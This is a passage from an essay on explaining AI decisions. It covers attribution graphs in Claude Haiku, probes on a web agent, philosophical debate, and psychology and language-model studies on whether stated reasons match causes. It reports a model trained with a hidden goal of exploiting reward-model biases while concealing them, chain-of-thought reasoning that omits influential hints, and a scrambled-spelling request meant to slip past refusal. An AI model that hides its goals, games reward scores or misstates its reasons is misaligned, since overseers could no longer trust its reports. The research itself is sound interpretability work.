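Ameisen and colleagues train new components to do the work of the neurons. They call these components features, although elsewhere the word usually means a model's inputs. Each feature calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's list and becomes active only if the sum exceeds a threshold. An active feature adds its own pattern of numbers to the output of its layer and of later layers. Training looks for the weights and patterns that make

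Σ (output of the neurons − output of the features)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

as small as possible over a large amount of text. The first term makes the features reproduce what the neurons compute. The second keeps most features inactive at any moment. The largest replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active for each token.

The penalty is meant to make the features easier to understand. In the earlier example of a network with two neurons, wheels activated the first, grass the second, and fur both. A replacement could have one feature for each of the three. When both neurons are active, the fur feature alone can reproduce their activity with a smaller penalty than the wheels and grass features together. Fur is the correct interpretation for most such pictures, but not for a picture of a car on a meadow, which contains wheels and grass.

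The replacement is an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on text that the original continued correctly but without great confidence. The replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The replacement for Haiku reproduced the neurons' output less accurately, with an error of about 22%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model's replacement.

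To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the features' output differs from the neurons'. They also keep the attention patterns that the original model used for that prompt. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the features work the same way as the neurons, because the corrections would produce it even if the features reproduced the neurons' output poorly.

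### Drawing and testing an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the corrected replacement calculates one output token. It shows the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the most likely outputs, with arrows between them. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is

(activity of the first feature) × (weight connecting it to the second)

and the arrows that reach a feature add up to its total input. For example, a feature with an activity of 4 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 2. Another with an activity of 3 and a weight of −0.2 contributes −0.6. If the receiving feature has no other inputs and its threshold is 1, the total of 1.4 activates it.

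Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, they convert each arrow into the share it supplies of the receiving node's input, multiply the shares along each path to the output, and add up the results. If one feature supplies half of another's input, and the second supplies 40% of the output's, the path from the first through the second to the output counts for 20%. On one prompt, the usual setting kept 55 nodes, which scored 0.70 on a measure of how much of the important input they accounted for. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87.

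People then label the features by reading examples of text that activate them, and group features with similar roles. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by suppressing a group of features in that model, often by reversing the sign of its activity. They check whether the other features and the output change as they should if the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they saw the test results.

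The tests are much coarser than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once, in whichever layers produce the largest effect, and check only the direction of the result. Their procedure also guarantees some of the predicted effects in earlier layers, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence. The graphs predict effects fairly well a few layers after a change, but much less well many layers later.

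### Two routes to 95

When asked to add 36 and 59, Haiku answered 95. The graph showed that it had estimated the size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately.

To estimate the size of the sum, the model used features for numbers near 36 and near 60. These activated a feature for adding two such numbers, which activated a feature for sums near 92. To find the last digit, the model used features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. These activated a feature for that combination, which activated features for sums ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

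The features for combinations are a necessary intermediate step. A feature that directly detected sums of 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Its input is the first number's contribution plus the second number's, and it is active when that input exceeds a threshold. Both pairs of sums use 1 and 2 as first numbers and 3 and 4 as second numbers, so the inputs for each pair add up to the same total. If both inputs in the first pair exceed the threshold, at least one in the second pair must too, and the feature would be active for a sum that isn't 5.

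Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. The features for the size of the sum remained mostly intact. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, whereas the last digit of 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

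The model uses the same features outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of academic references, the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 helped Haiku predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence for the account than the original sum alone, because the researchers found the feature in one task and used it to predict an effect in another.

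When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph for the answer 95 contained the same features as before. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the last digits, but the model estimated the size of the sum separately. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process.

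The schoolbook explanation still justifies the answer, and someone checking only that 95 is correct does not need the graph. But the explanation is a poor guide to how the model will behave on other sums, and providing such a guide is Zerilli's second condition. The difference matters more for a medical recommendation, because nobody can check it by redoing a calculation.

### A question for a pregnant patient

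Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a medical case. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When asked for one other symptom to check, the model chose visual disturbances.

The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, but the graph contained features for it. The pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure features. The features for the other symptoms contributed much less. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms of preeclampsia, including visual disturbances. The graph also showed weaker support for an alternative, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

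When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative diagnosis. This supports the graph's account, in which preeclampsia led to the original answer. Haiku also went on to name preeclampsia in its written answer, so its stated reason matched the graph here.

A doctor reviewing the recommendation could read the graph as a reason for it. A pregnant woman with high blood pressure may have preeclampsia, and visual disturbances would support that diagnosis. The doctor could judge this reasoning without knowing anything about neural networks, and might ask whether the liver results deserved more weight. This explanation is drawn from the model's parts, but it is short and resembles the reasons people give, as Zerilli and colleagues recommend.

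However, this was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues say it does not show that doctors can rely on such tools without their own expertise. In another case, a 45-year-old man had become tired and breathless over a month, and his ankles swelled in the evenings. The model suggested asking about chest pain. This is a good question because chest pain helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. But the features for a blockage received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two conditions, so a reviewer would not know whether it had a sensible reason for suggesting the question.

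### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A reviewer who has to explain a disputed decision can't move on to another prompt when the graph is uninformative, as researchers can.

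Some graphs leave out the decisive step because they take the attention layers as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph linked this answer to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but not to anything that explained how the model identified the right year.

In other graphs, the corrections hide the cause of the model's output. For example, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program that searches for passwords. The graph represented the scrambled words almost entirely with corrections, which have no readable meaning, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

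A graph also normally shows only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default in conversations. Features for familiar people suppress them, which is part of why the model will say what sport Michael Jordan plays. The researchers found this by comparing Jordan with an unknown name, Michael Batkin, which gives a contrastive explanation of why the model answered in one case and declined in the other.

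The labels are another source of error. Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can test a feature on every pair of numbers up to 99. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 for one that detects sums ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be much more common with subtler ideas, such as different kinds of refusal. A label can also be too general. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve, so a group labelled "say 'during'" combines several narrower features. A doctor who reads "preeclampsia" on a diagram relies on someone's judgment about which features belong under that label.

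The free library described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) draws attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. Haiku's weights are not public, so a patient who wanted to contest its advice would also need Anthropic's cooperation.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Attribution graphs describe a network's activity using a replacement model. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into simpler parts that add up to the original weights.

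For example, a layer with two inputs, *a* and *b*, might have the outputs in the first row of this table:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 2a + b | a + 2b |
| Part 1 | 1.5a + 1.5b | 1.5a + 1.5b |
| Part 2 | 0.5a − 0.5b | −0.5a + 0.5b |

Part 1 depends only on the sum of the inputs and part 2 only on their difference. The whole output therefore comes from part 1 when both inputs are 1, and from part 2 when they are 1 and −1. Looking at the weights one by one would not reveal this division, because the original weight of 2 combines 1.5 from part 1 with 0.5 from part 2.

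There are many other ways to divide the same weights. They could be divided into one part for each output, for example, and the parts would still add up to the original. The method looks for simple parts and a division in which each input needs only a few of them. If the two inputs were always equal or opposite, the table's division would need only one part in each case, while the division by outputs would need both. On other data, the table's division might not have this advantage.

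Dividing the weights into parts with nothing left over avoids the corrections that hid the cause of Haiku's refusal. But a person still has to work out what each part does, and a reviewer still has to decide whether the model should have done it.

### A web agent that invented buttons

An attribution graph explains one token, but many decisions involve long answers or a series of actions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model carrying out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when told to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's website, it tried to type in a search box that was not among the options, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

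The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal numbers, to distinguish invented actions from valid ones. Before the model had written any tokens, the probe scored a random invented action as more likely to be invented than a random valid one about 80% of the time. Shifting the internal numbers along a direction found by a similar probe corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, invented actions would fall from about a third of the total to about a tenth.

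The probe did not explain the errors. When the researchers presented the same kind of list in a different format, the probe's predictions became much worse and the correction lost much of its effect, so the direction they had found partly reflected the list's format. They also looked for the components responsible, but their best adjustment to a chosen set fixed only 8.9% of the errors.

The information behind a choice also varied from step to step, so an explanation that was correct for one click could be wrong for the next. Scrambling the list of actions disrupted the model's valid choices when the list was their only source. In about half of the valid steps, however, the model had already used the same item and could recover it from its record of past actions.

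Zerilli argued that a perfect simulation could predict everything a system did without explaining why. The probe is a practical example. It can help an engineer who wants fewer errors, but a customer whose agent ordered the wrong item would learn from it only that an error was likely, not what had led to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that tests of behaviour miss.

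### Understanding whole systems

Some philosophers think we should study the whole model instead of explaining one output at a time. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires knowing how a trained system's parts work together, because nobody can test every situation that may arise. They recommend studying complex models the way biologists study organisms, by identifying the parts, working out their functions and experimenting on them.

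Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. A relevance map might highlight the label, but it would not explain why the label affected CLIP's answer more than the apple did. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that responded both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other pictures.

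Kästner and Crook accept that narrower methods can explain particular outputs. Someone reviewing the apple's classification could remove the label, run the model again and see that the label caused the error. Knowing about the neurons is more valuable to a regulator deciding whether an airport may use a similar model to look for weapons, because it helps the regulator anticipate errors.

Circuit tracing does not yet provide this wider understanding. Ameisen and colleagues tried to map the connections between features across all prompts. They succeeded for simple addition, but most other connections were hard to interpret. One reason is that two features can be strongly connected even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect on the model's behavior.

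### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes the more specific aim of identifying a system's propositional attitudes, which include beliefs, desires, intentions and credences (degrees of belief, such as 25% confidence that it will rain today). Chalmers would look for beliefs and desires among a model's parts, whereas Zerilli and colleagues had turned to them as an alternative to describing the parts.

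Chalmers argues that finding the concepts in a model is not enough. Even if researchers found that a model represented the claim that Australians are unsuccessful, they would not know whether it believed this, wanted it, gave it some probability or supposed it. Similarly, in the medical example, the graph shows that Haiku represented preeclampsia and that this led to its question, but not how probable the model took preeclampsia to be. A doctor would want to know that probability, since a 90% chance might call for immediate treatment and a 20% chance for more tests.

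One experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that researchers can sometimes identify something like a goal in a model. The experiment used a model that other researchers had given a hidden goal. Those researchers first trained it on invented reports about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to these reports, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had not been directly trained to exploit, including the one about poems.

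Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 of their short test conversations, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would start an extra verse after a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. Evidence from inside the model therefore supports the explanation that it added the verse to please the reward model.

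The same reason explains another answer less well. When asked for the best ingredient in soup, the model replied "chocolate". The bias features contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But features that are active in recipes of all kinds contributed more. Lindsey and colleagues think training had also given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate with food. An explanation that cited only the goal would omit the stronger influence.

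This is encouraging for Chalmers's proposal, but the researchers already knew about the hidden aim and what it would look like. Someone reviewing a loan refusal usually wouldn't know what to look for. A goal found this way would also need testing on further decisions, because a model may pursue it in some cases and follow a habit in others.

### Several accounts of the same decision

Different methods can produce different accounts of the same calculation. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of replacement on a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's partner blank. In one kind, each feature contributes to a single layer, and the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. In the kind they prefer, features contribute to many layers, and these steps merged into one. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it does not show a loop in which features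 for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, see no need to choose a single true account. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of cells, organs or behaviour, depending on what they want to know. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps researchers understand cause and effect, make predictions and intervene.

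This is sensible when the accounts differ only in detail, as the Copenhagen graphs do, but less helpful when they would lead a reviewer to different verdicts. Suppose a network refuses a loan when the evidence against an applicant reaches 4. One circuit adds 5 for missed payments, and another adds 5 for living in a particular district. If an applicant has missed payments and lives in that district, the network still refuses with either circuit switched off. One investigator could therefore present missed payments as a sufficient explanation, and another could present the district.

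If the law forbids using the district, the first explanation leaves out the violation. It correctly describes what was enough to refuse this applicant, but the network would also refuse a neighbour who had never missed a payment. A reviewer who receives one circuit should therefore ask whether the network would still refuse the applicant without it and, if so, what else contributed to the refusal.

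## Whether stated reasons match actual causes, in people and in language models

A reviewer could similarly ask a human loan officer, "Would you still have refused this applicant if they had lived in another district?" The officer would probably answer immediately and in good faith, but could easily be wrong. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for decades. Their findings on how well people's reasons describe what led to their decisions are relevant to the proposal that automated decisions should come with human-style reasons.

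### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everybody denied its influence when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers usually look at everything before they choose, which favours whatever they see last.

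In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to name Tide. On average, eight such cues raised the share of students giving the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. Instead they said, for example, that their mothers used Tide. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that these had probably affected them, but such reports did not reliably match the cues' actual effects. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for another, the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number probably influenced.

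A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier had a similar result. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, and all of these people credited the twirling, though Maier had found that it didn't help.

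Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for the causes of their behaviour often judge what would plausibly cause it, rather than look back at what happened in their minds. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. A description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, but 86% of those who read it said it had made the passage more moving. Students who read a version without the description predicted almost the same effect as those readers reported. They couldn't have been remembering how the description affected them, so both groups were probably relying on a shared belief about what moves readers.

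On this account, people correctly report what influenced them when the influence is noticeable and plausible. A loan officer who says that missed payments led to a refusal is probably right, because the payments are prominent in the file and obviously relevant. The same officer may be less accurate about how an applicant's accent affected the decision.

Nisbett and Wilson showed students recordings of a teacher with a European accent. Students who saw him being warm mostly liked his accent, appearance and mannerisms, while those who saw him being cold mostly found them irritating. The second group said these traits had lowered their opinion of him, although it was their dislike of him that had made the traits irritating. A recruiter who made this mistake might sincerely blame a candidate's accent, and a reviewer would then investigate the accent instead of whatever had made the recruiter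 dislike the candidate.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes, so their experiments do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of a related experiment found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

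*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings, argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with the causes of that process. A shopper might report accurately that the last pair seemed softest without knowing that its position had made it seem so. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but a reviewer also needs to know the causes. If a parole officer truthfully reports that a prisoner seemed dangerous, the reviewer must still find out whether the prisoner's ethnicity made him seem so.

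### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

The stocking survey shows a pattern across a group, but it can't show which individuals were wrong about their reasons, because some people who chose the pair on the right would have chosen it wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual cases. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

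Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) when they happened. The researchers put the total at no more than 26% when they included switches that participants said afterwards they had noticed. Making the two faces less alike did not significantly improve detection. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants immediately noticed no more than 27% of switches.

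Some of the reasons participants gave could not have been true. Some answers cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. Others still described the original choice, for example by praising a smile while the participant was looking at a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues asked independent raters to compare reasons for switched and unswitched choices, and the raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. So a reviewer cannot assume that a confident, detailed explanation is true.

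Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that later interviews confirmed participants had not just been too shy to mention the switch. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, experiments have found the effect even when they take account of attention, engagement with the task and social pressures.

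Choosing between two faces takes seconds and has no consequences, but a judge who spends weeks writing a judgment would surely notice if someone reversed the verdict. The experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice, but they do not measure how often officials do so.

### Believing that one understands a judge

People tend to overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) compared this tendency for human and algorithmic decision-makers in three online experiments with about 400 respondents each. Respondents read about a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist, or about an algorithm doing the same job, and rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half rated it straight away, while the other half first had to explain the process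 in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they could not.

| Decision | Human, rated straight away | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video job interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Respondents who rated their understanding straight away rated it 1.39 points higher for the judge than for the algorithm. Among those who first tried to explain, the difference was only 0.19 points. It also shrank for the other two decisions, although it was still 0.80 points in favor of the recruiter over the algorithm.

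Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that a judge does the same. To test this, they told some respondents that predicting reoffending is easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told others the opposite. Those told it was easy overestimated their understanding of the judge more than that of the algorithm. Those told it was difficult showed no significant difference. Asking respondents to list how they differed from a radiologist had a similar effect.

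The ratings measure how well people feel they understand a decision-maker, not how well they actually understand it. Respondents also had only a short description of the judge or the algorithm. A defendant who has read a judge's written reasons, or the four lines of the Broward rule list, has more information than that. The experiments help explain why people worry more about secret algorithms than about judges who give no reasons, but they can't show that the two are equally hard to understand.

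### The double-standard argument

Zerilli and colleagues used psychological findings of this kind to argue that people hold automated decisions to an unfairly high standard. They pointed out that hunches and first impressions influence decisions about loans and parole, and people then invent respectable reasons for them. They also cited research suggesting that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. A judge may settle on a fair outcome before looking for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's impression of a witness. They argued that if society accepts ordinary reasons for such decisions, it should not insist on seeing the inner workings of a machine.

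Zerilli and colleagues also considered the reply that committees and juries make people defend their views to each other. They cited a well-known experiment in which people trying to jump a queue for a photocopier succeeded more often if they said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, than if they gave no reason. They concluded that having to give a reason does not guarantee a good one, but granted that queuing for a photocopier is not much like sitting on a public committee.

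The experiments show, as this argument claims, that human reasons can be badly wrong, but they did not compare human reasons with a machine's. Even if the two are equally unreliable, that does not make the machine's reasons good enough. A parole authority might respond by asking more of its officers as well, for example by having them record their reasons before seeing a prisoner's photograph.

A model is easier to investigate than a person in at least one respect. The Rotterdam reporters could change everyone in the records to a woman and run the model again, but nobody can ask a caseworker to reassess a family with one fact changed and no memory of the first assessment. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if they became considerably more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They saw no comparable case for demanding more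 transparency, partly because they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. The fact that a model can be rerun is such an argument. It justifies asking a model's owner for tests that nobody could carry out on an official, although these tests require access only to the model's outputs, not its parts.

### Peters on living up to one's reasons

Hill divides the double-standard argument into two premises. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the first, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. Peters argues that when people give a reason, they not only describe their minds but also commit themselves to acting consistently with it, because others will criticise them if they don't. A recruiter who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience will face awkward questions if she then hires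 someone with even less. To avoid this, she may start to decide by experience, even if it had nothing to do with the first rejection. An explanation that was false when she gave it would then become a good guide to her later decisions. Philosophers call this effect of self-description "mindshaping".

Peters finds some support in later work on switched choices. When participants chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had given reasons for, although they had originally rejected it. In another study, experimenters misled people about how they had rated a political statement, and many accepted the false rating as their own. The change of attitude could last a week, especially if they had given reasons for it.

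The explanation programs that Peters has in mind have no such effect, because they describe a model's decisions without changing the model. He imagines a program that attributes predictions of reoffending to age, although the model uses ethnicity. Like the race rule that Rudin warned about, this explanation often predicts the right result, but it will remain false until a programmer corrects it, however often the program repeats it. Peters worries that people who receive such reasons will trust them as they trust a doctor's, mistakenly assuming that the system will behave consistently with them.

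Peters's argument does little for the person whose case is under review. The rejected candidate wants to know why the recruiter rejected him, and Peters accepts that a commitment to be consistent later cannot change the cause of a past decision. His argument concerns whether reasons help people predict what a decision-maker will do next.

The evidence about later decisions is also limited. Picking the same face again does not show that someone would apply the stated reason to new faces. A participant who praised a woman's earrings might not prefer a face with earrings in the next pair. Peters also argues that people must usually live up to their reasons because they are seldom accused of inconsistency, but such accusations may be rare because few people can compare decisions. The black applicant whom a bank refused with a credit score of 680 had only one letter, and could not see that the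 bank accepted white applicants with the same score.

Peters limits his claim to a comparison between one person and one system. An organisation, however, can make the commitment that a program cannot. If a bank tells an applicant that it requires a score of 720, a regulator can hold the bank to that figure whether a clerk or a program wrote the letter. The bank could keep its word by building that rule into the model or by checking each new decision against the rule.

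Peters also mentions Maclure's objection that institutions may correct for the weaknesses of individual human reasoning through judicial norms and other social checks. This is persuasive for courts, where a judge's reasons are open to appeal, but less so for a caseworker whose reasons nobody reads. An institution could also open a model's decisions to appeal, so the advantage may belong to any decision that someone checks, whether a person or a model makes it.

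### Hill on unfamiliar mistakes

Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but denies that this would make a demand for more transparency mistaken, because he is concerned with how the hidden processes behave. He argues that people's hidden processes are stable, similar from person to person, and reasonably safe, because they evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly, so their hidden processes may produce decisions that no person would make.

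He takes his extreme example, a system that turns the universe into paper clips, from writers who fear that AI could destroy humanity. His more ordinary example is discrimination. He writes that people will continue to be racist in predictable ways, but that AI may find new ways to be racist and new ways to hide it.

The horse classifier is better evidence for Hill than the paper clips. No person would decide that a photograph showed a horse because of a copyright tag, and researchers used the collection for years without suspecting that a classifier might. Familiar human faults are easier to guard against. Someone reviewing a human decision knows from experience to look for prejudice, tiredness or favouritism, and an organiser who knows about the stocking survey can shuffle the items to reduce the effect of position.

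Hill's description of human opacity as safe is harder to accept. Prejudice is familiar, but courts and lenders have not eliminated it, and its predictability does little to help the people it harms. Some AI systems are also stable. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees always gave the same record the same score, while a caseworker might not. Hill's argument is most convincing for a new, little-tested model and becomes weaker as reviewers learn how the model fails.

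Even where the argument succeeds, it does not show that reviewers need to see a model's parts. The researchers needed access to the horse classifier to make the maps that revealed the tag, but they confirmed the tag's effect by editing photographs. Hill gives a reason to look harder for strange grounds for a model's decisions, but the best way to find them depends on the model.

### Hints that change a language model's answer

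Peters was writing about separate programs that explain a model's outputs, but language models can write their own reasons. Many now write a line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because each new word depends on the text so far, this reasoning can influence the answer, unlike an explanation that a second program adds afterwards. A model also has access to reasons it gave earlier in the same conversation. Experiments are needed to test whether the written reasoning mentions what actually influenced the answer.

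*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an influential 2025 test in which Chen and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions with added hints pointing to a particular answer. When a hint had changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length was not a sign of honesty, just as detail was not among the people looking at faces.

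The test closely resembles the experiment with word pairs. In both, researchers add something that changes the answers and then see whether the explanations mention it. The models did somewhat better than the students, who almost never mentioned the word pairs unless asked. But comparing the results is loose, because a hint about the right answer is an obvious thing to mention, while few people would think of "ocean" and "moon" as a reason for naming a detergent.

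Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using the same six types of hint and 498 questions, 300 from a broad set of academic subjects and 198 from graduate-level science. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

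Acknowledgment rates also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged only 53.9% of the influential hints that invited them to agree with someone else's suggestion, and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Suppose a benefits officer asks a language model for a second opinion on a claim, and the file contains a colleague's view that the claim should fail. The model agrees and cites only the regulations. The officer may take this as independent support for the colleague's view, even though the model was partly repeating it.

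How much a reviewer should worry about an answer that mentions no hint depends on how often hints change answers, as well as on these percentages. Suppose that 1,000 files contain a colleague's view, which changes the model's answer in 300 of them, and that the model admits this in 60% of those 300 and never mentions the view in the other 700. Of the 820 answers that don't mention the colleague's view, 120, or about 15%, were changed by it. With an admission rate of 25%, the share would be about 24%, and with 90% it would be about 4%. Even at 90%, the reviewer would do well to remove the colleague's view and run the model again.

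Young's keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in the answer. A simpler possible explanation is that answers are usually shorter than the reasoning and leave out much else too. Either way, a decision subject who receives only the answer doesn't see the text most likely to mention the hint.

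The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that on one type of hint some of the methods agreed little more than by chance. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39% for one DeepSeek model and Young found 89.9% for a newer one, but given this uncertainty, the difference does not establish that the company's models improved by that much.

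Both studies planted the hints, whereas *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary test questions. One sign of the problem is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with different reasoning. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, giving a plausible argument each time. The two arguments cannot both come from one consistent belief about the rivers. The researchers found that models trained to reason before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

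A chain of thought that leaves something out can still be useful. Young cites researchers who argue that it may be highly informative about a model's behaviour without exactly matching the model's internal computation. An auditor who finds a chain of thought that gives a forbidden ground as a reason for a decision has learned something important, even if the ground goes unmentioned in many similar cases.

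### A false report that still sets a standard

Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant and tells him that the bank does not lend to anyone with two missed payments in the past year. In fact, the officer disliked the applicant's clothes and would have approved a better-dressed applicant with the same record. The stated reason is false as an account of what caused the refusal, but it also gives a standard that a reviewer can check without knowing anything about the officer's mind. The applicant may be able to show that he missed only one payment. A court can decide whether the law permits the rule, and an auditor can search for other customers who missed two payments and got their loans.

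A true account of the cause may offer none of this. If the officer had admitted to a bad feeling about the applicant, the reviewer would have an honest report but no rule to apply to other applicants. Similarly, an attribution of +7 for income and −6 for missed payments accurately describes one score without showing that the lender considers those numbers right.

The false report is dangerous when the legality of a decision depends on the real reason for it. If the officer had refused the applicant because of his race, the refusal would be discrimination even if the rule about missed payments was lawful and the applicant had broken it. Exposing this would require a comparison with other files, as with the bank's letter about a credit score of 720.

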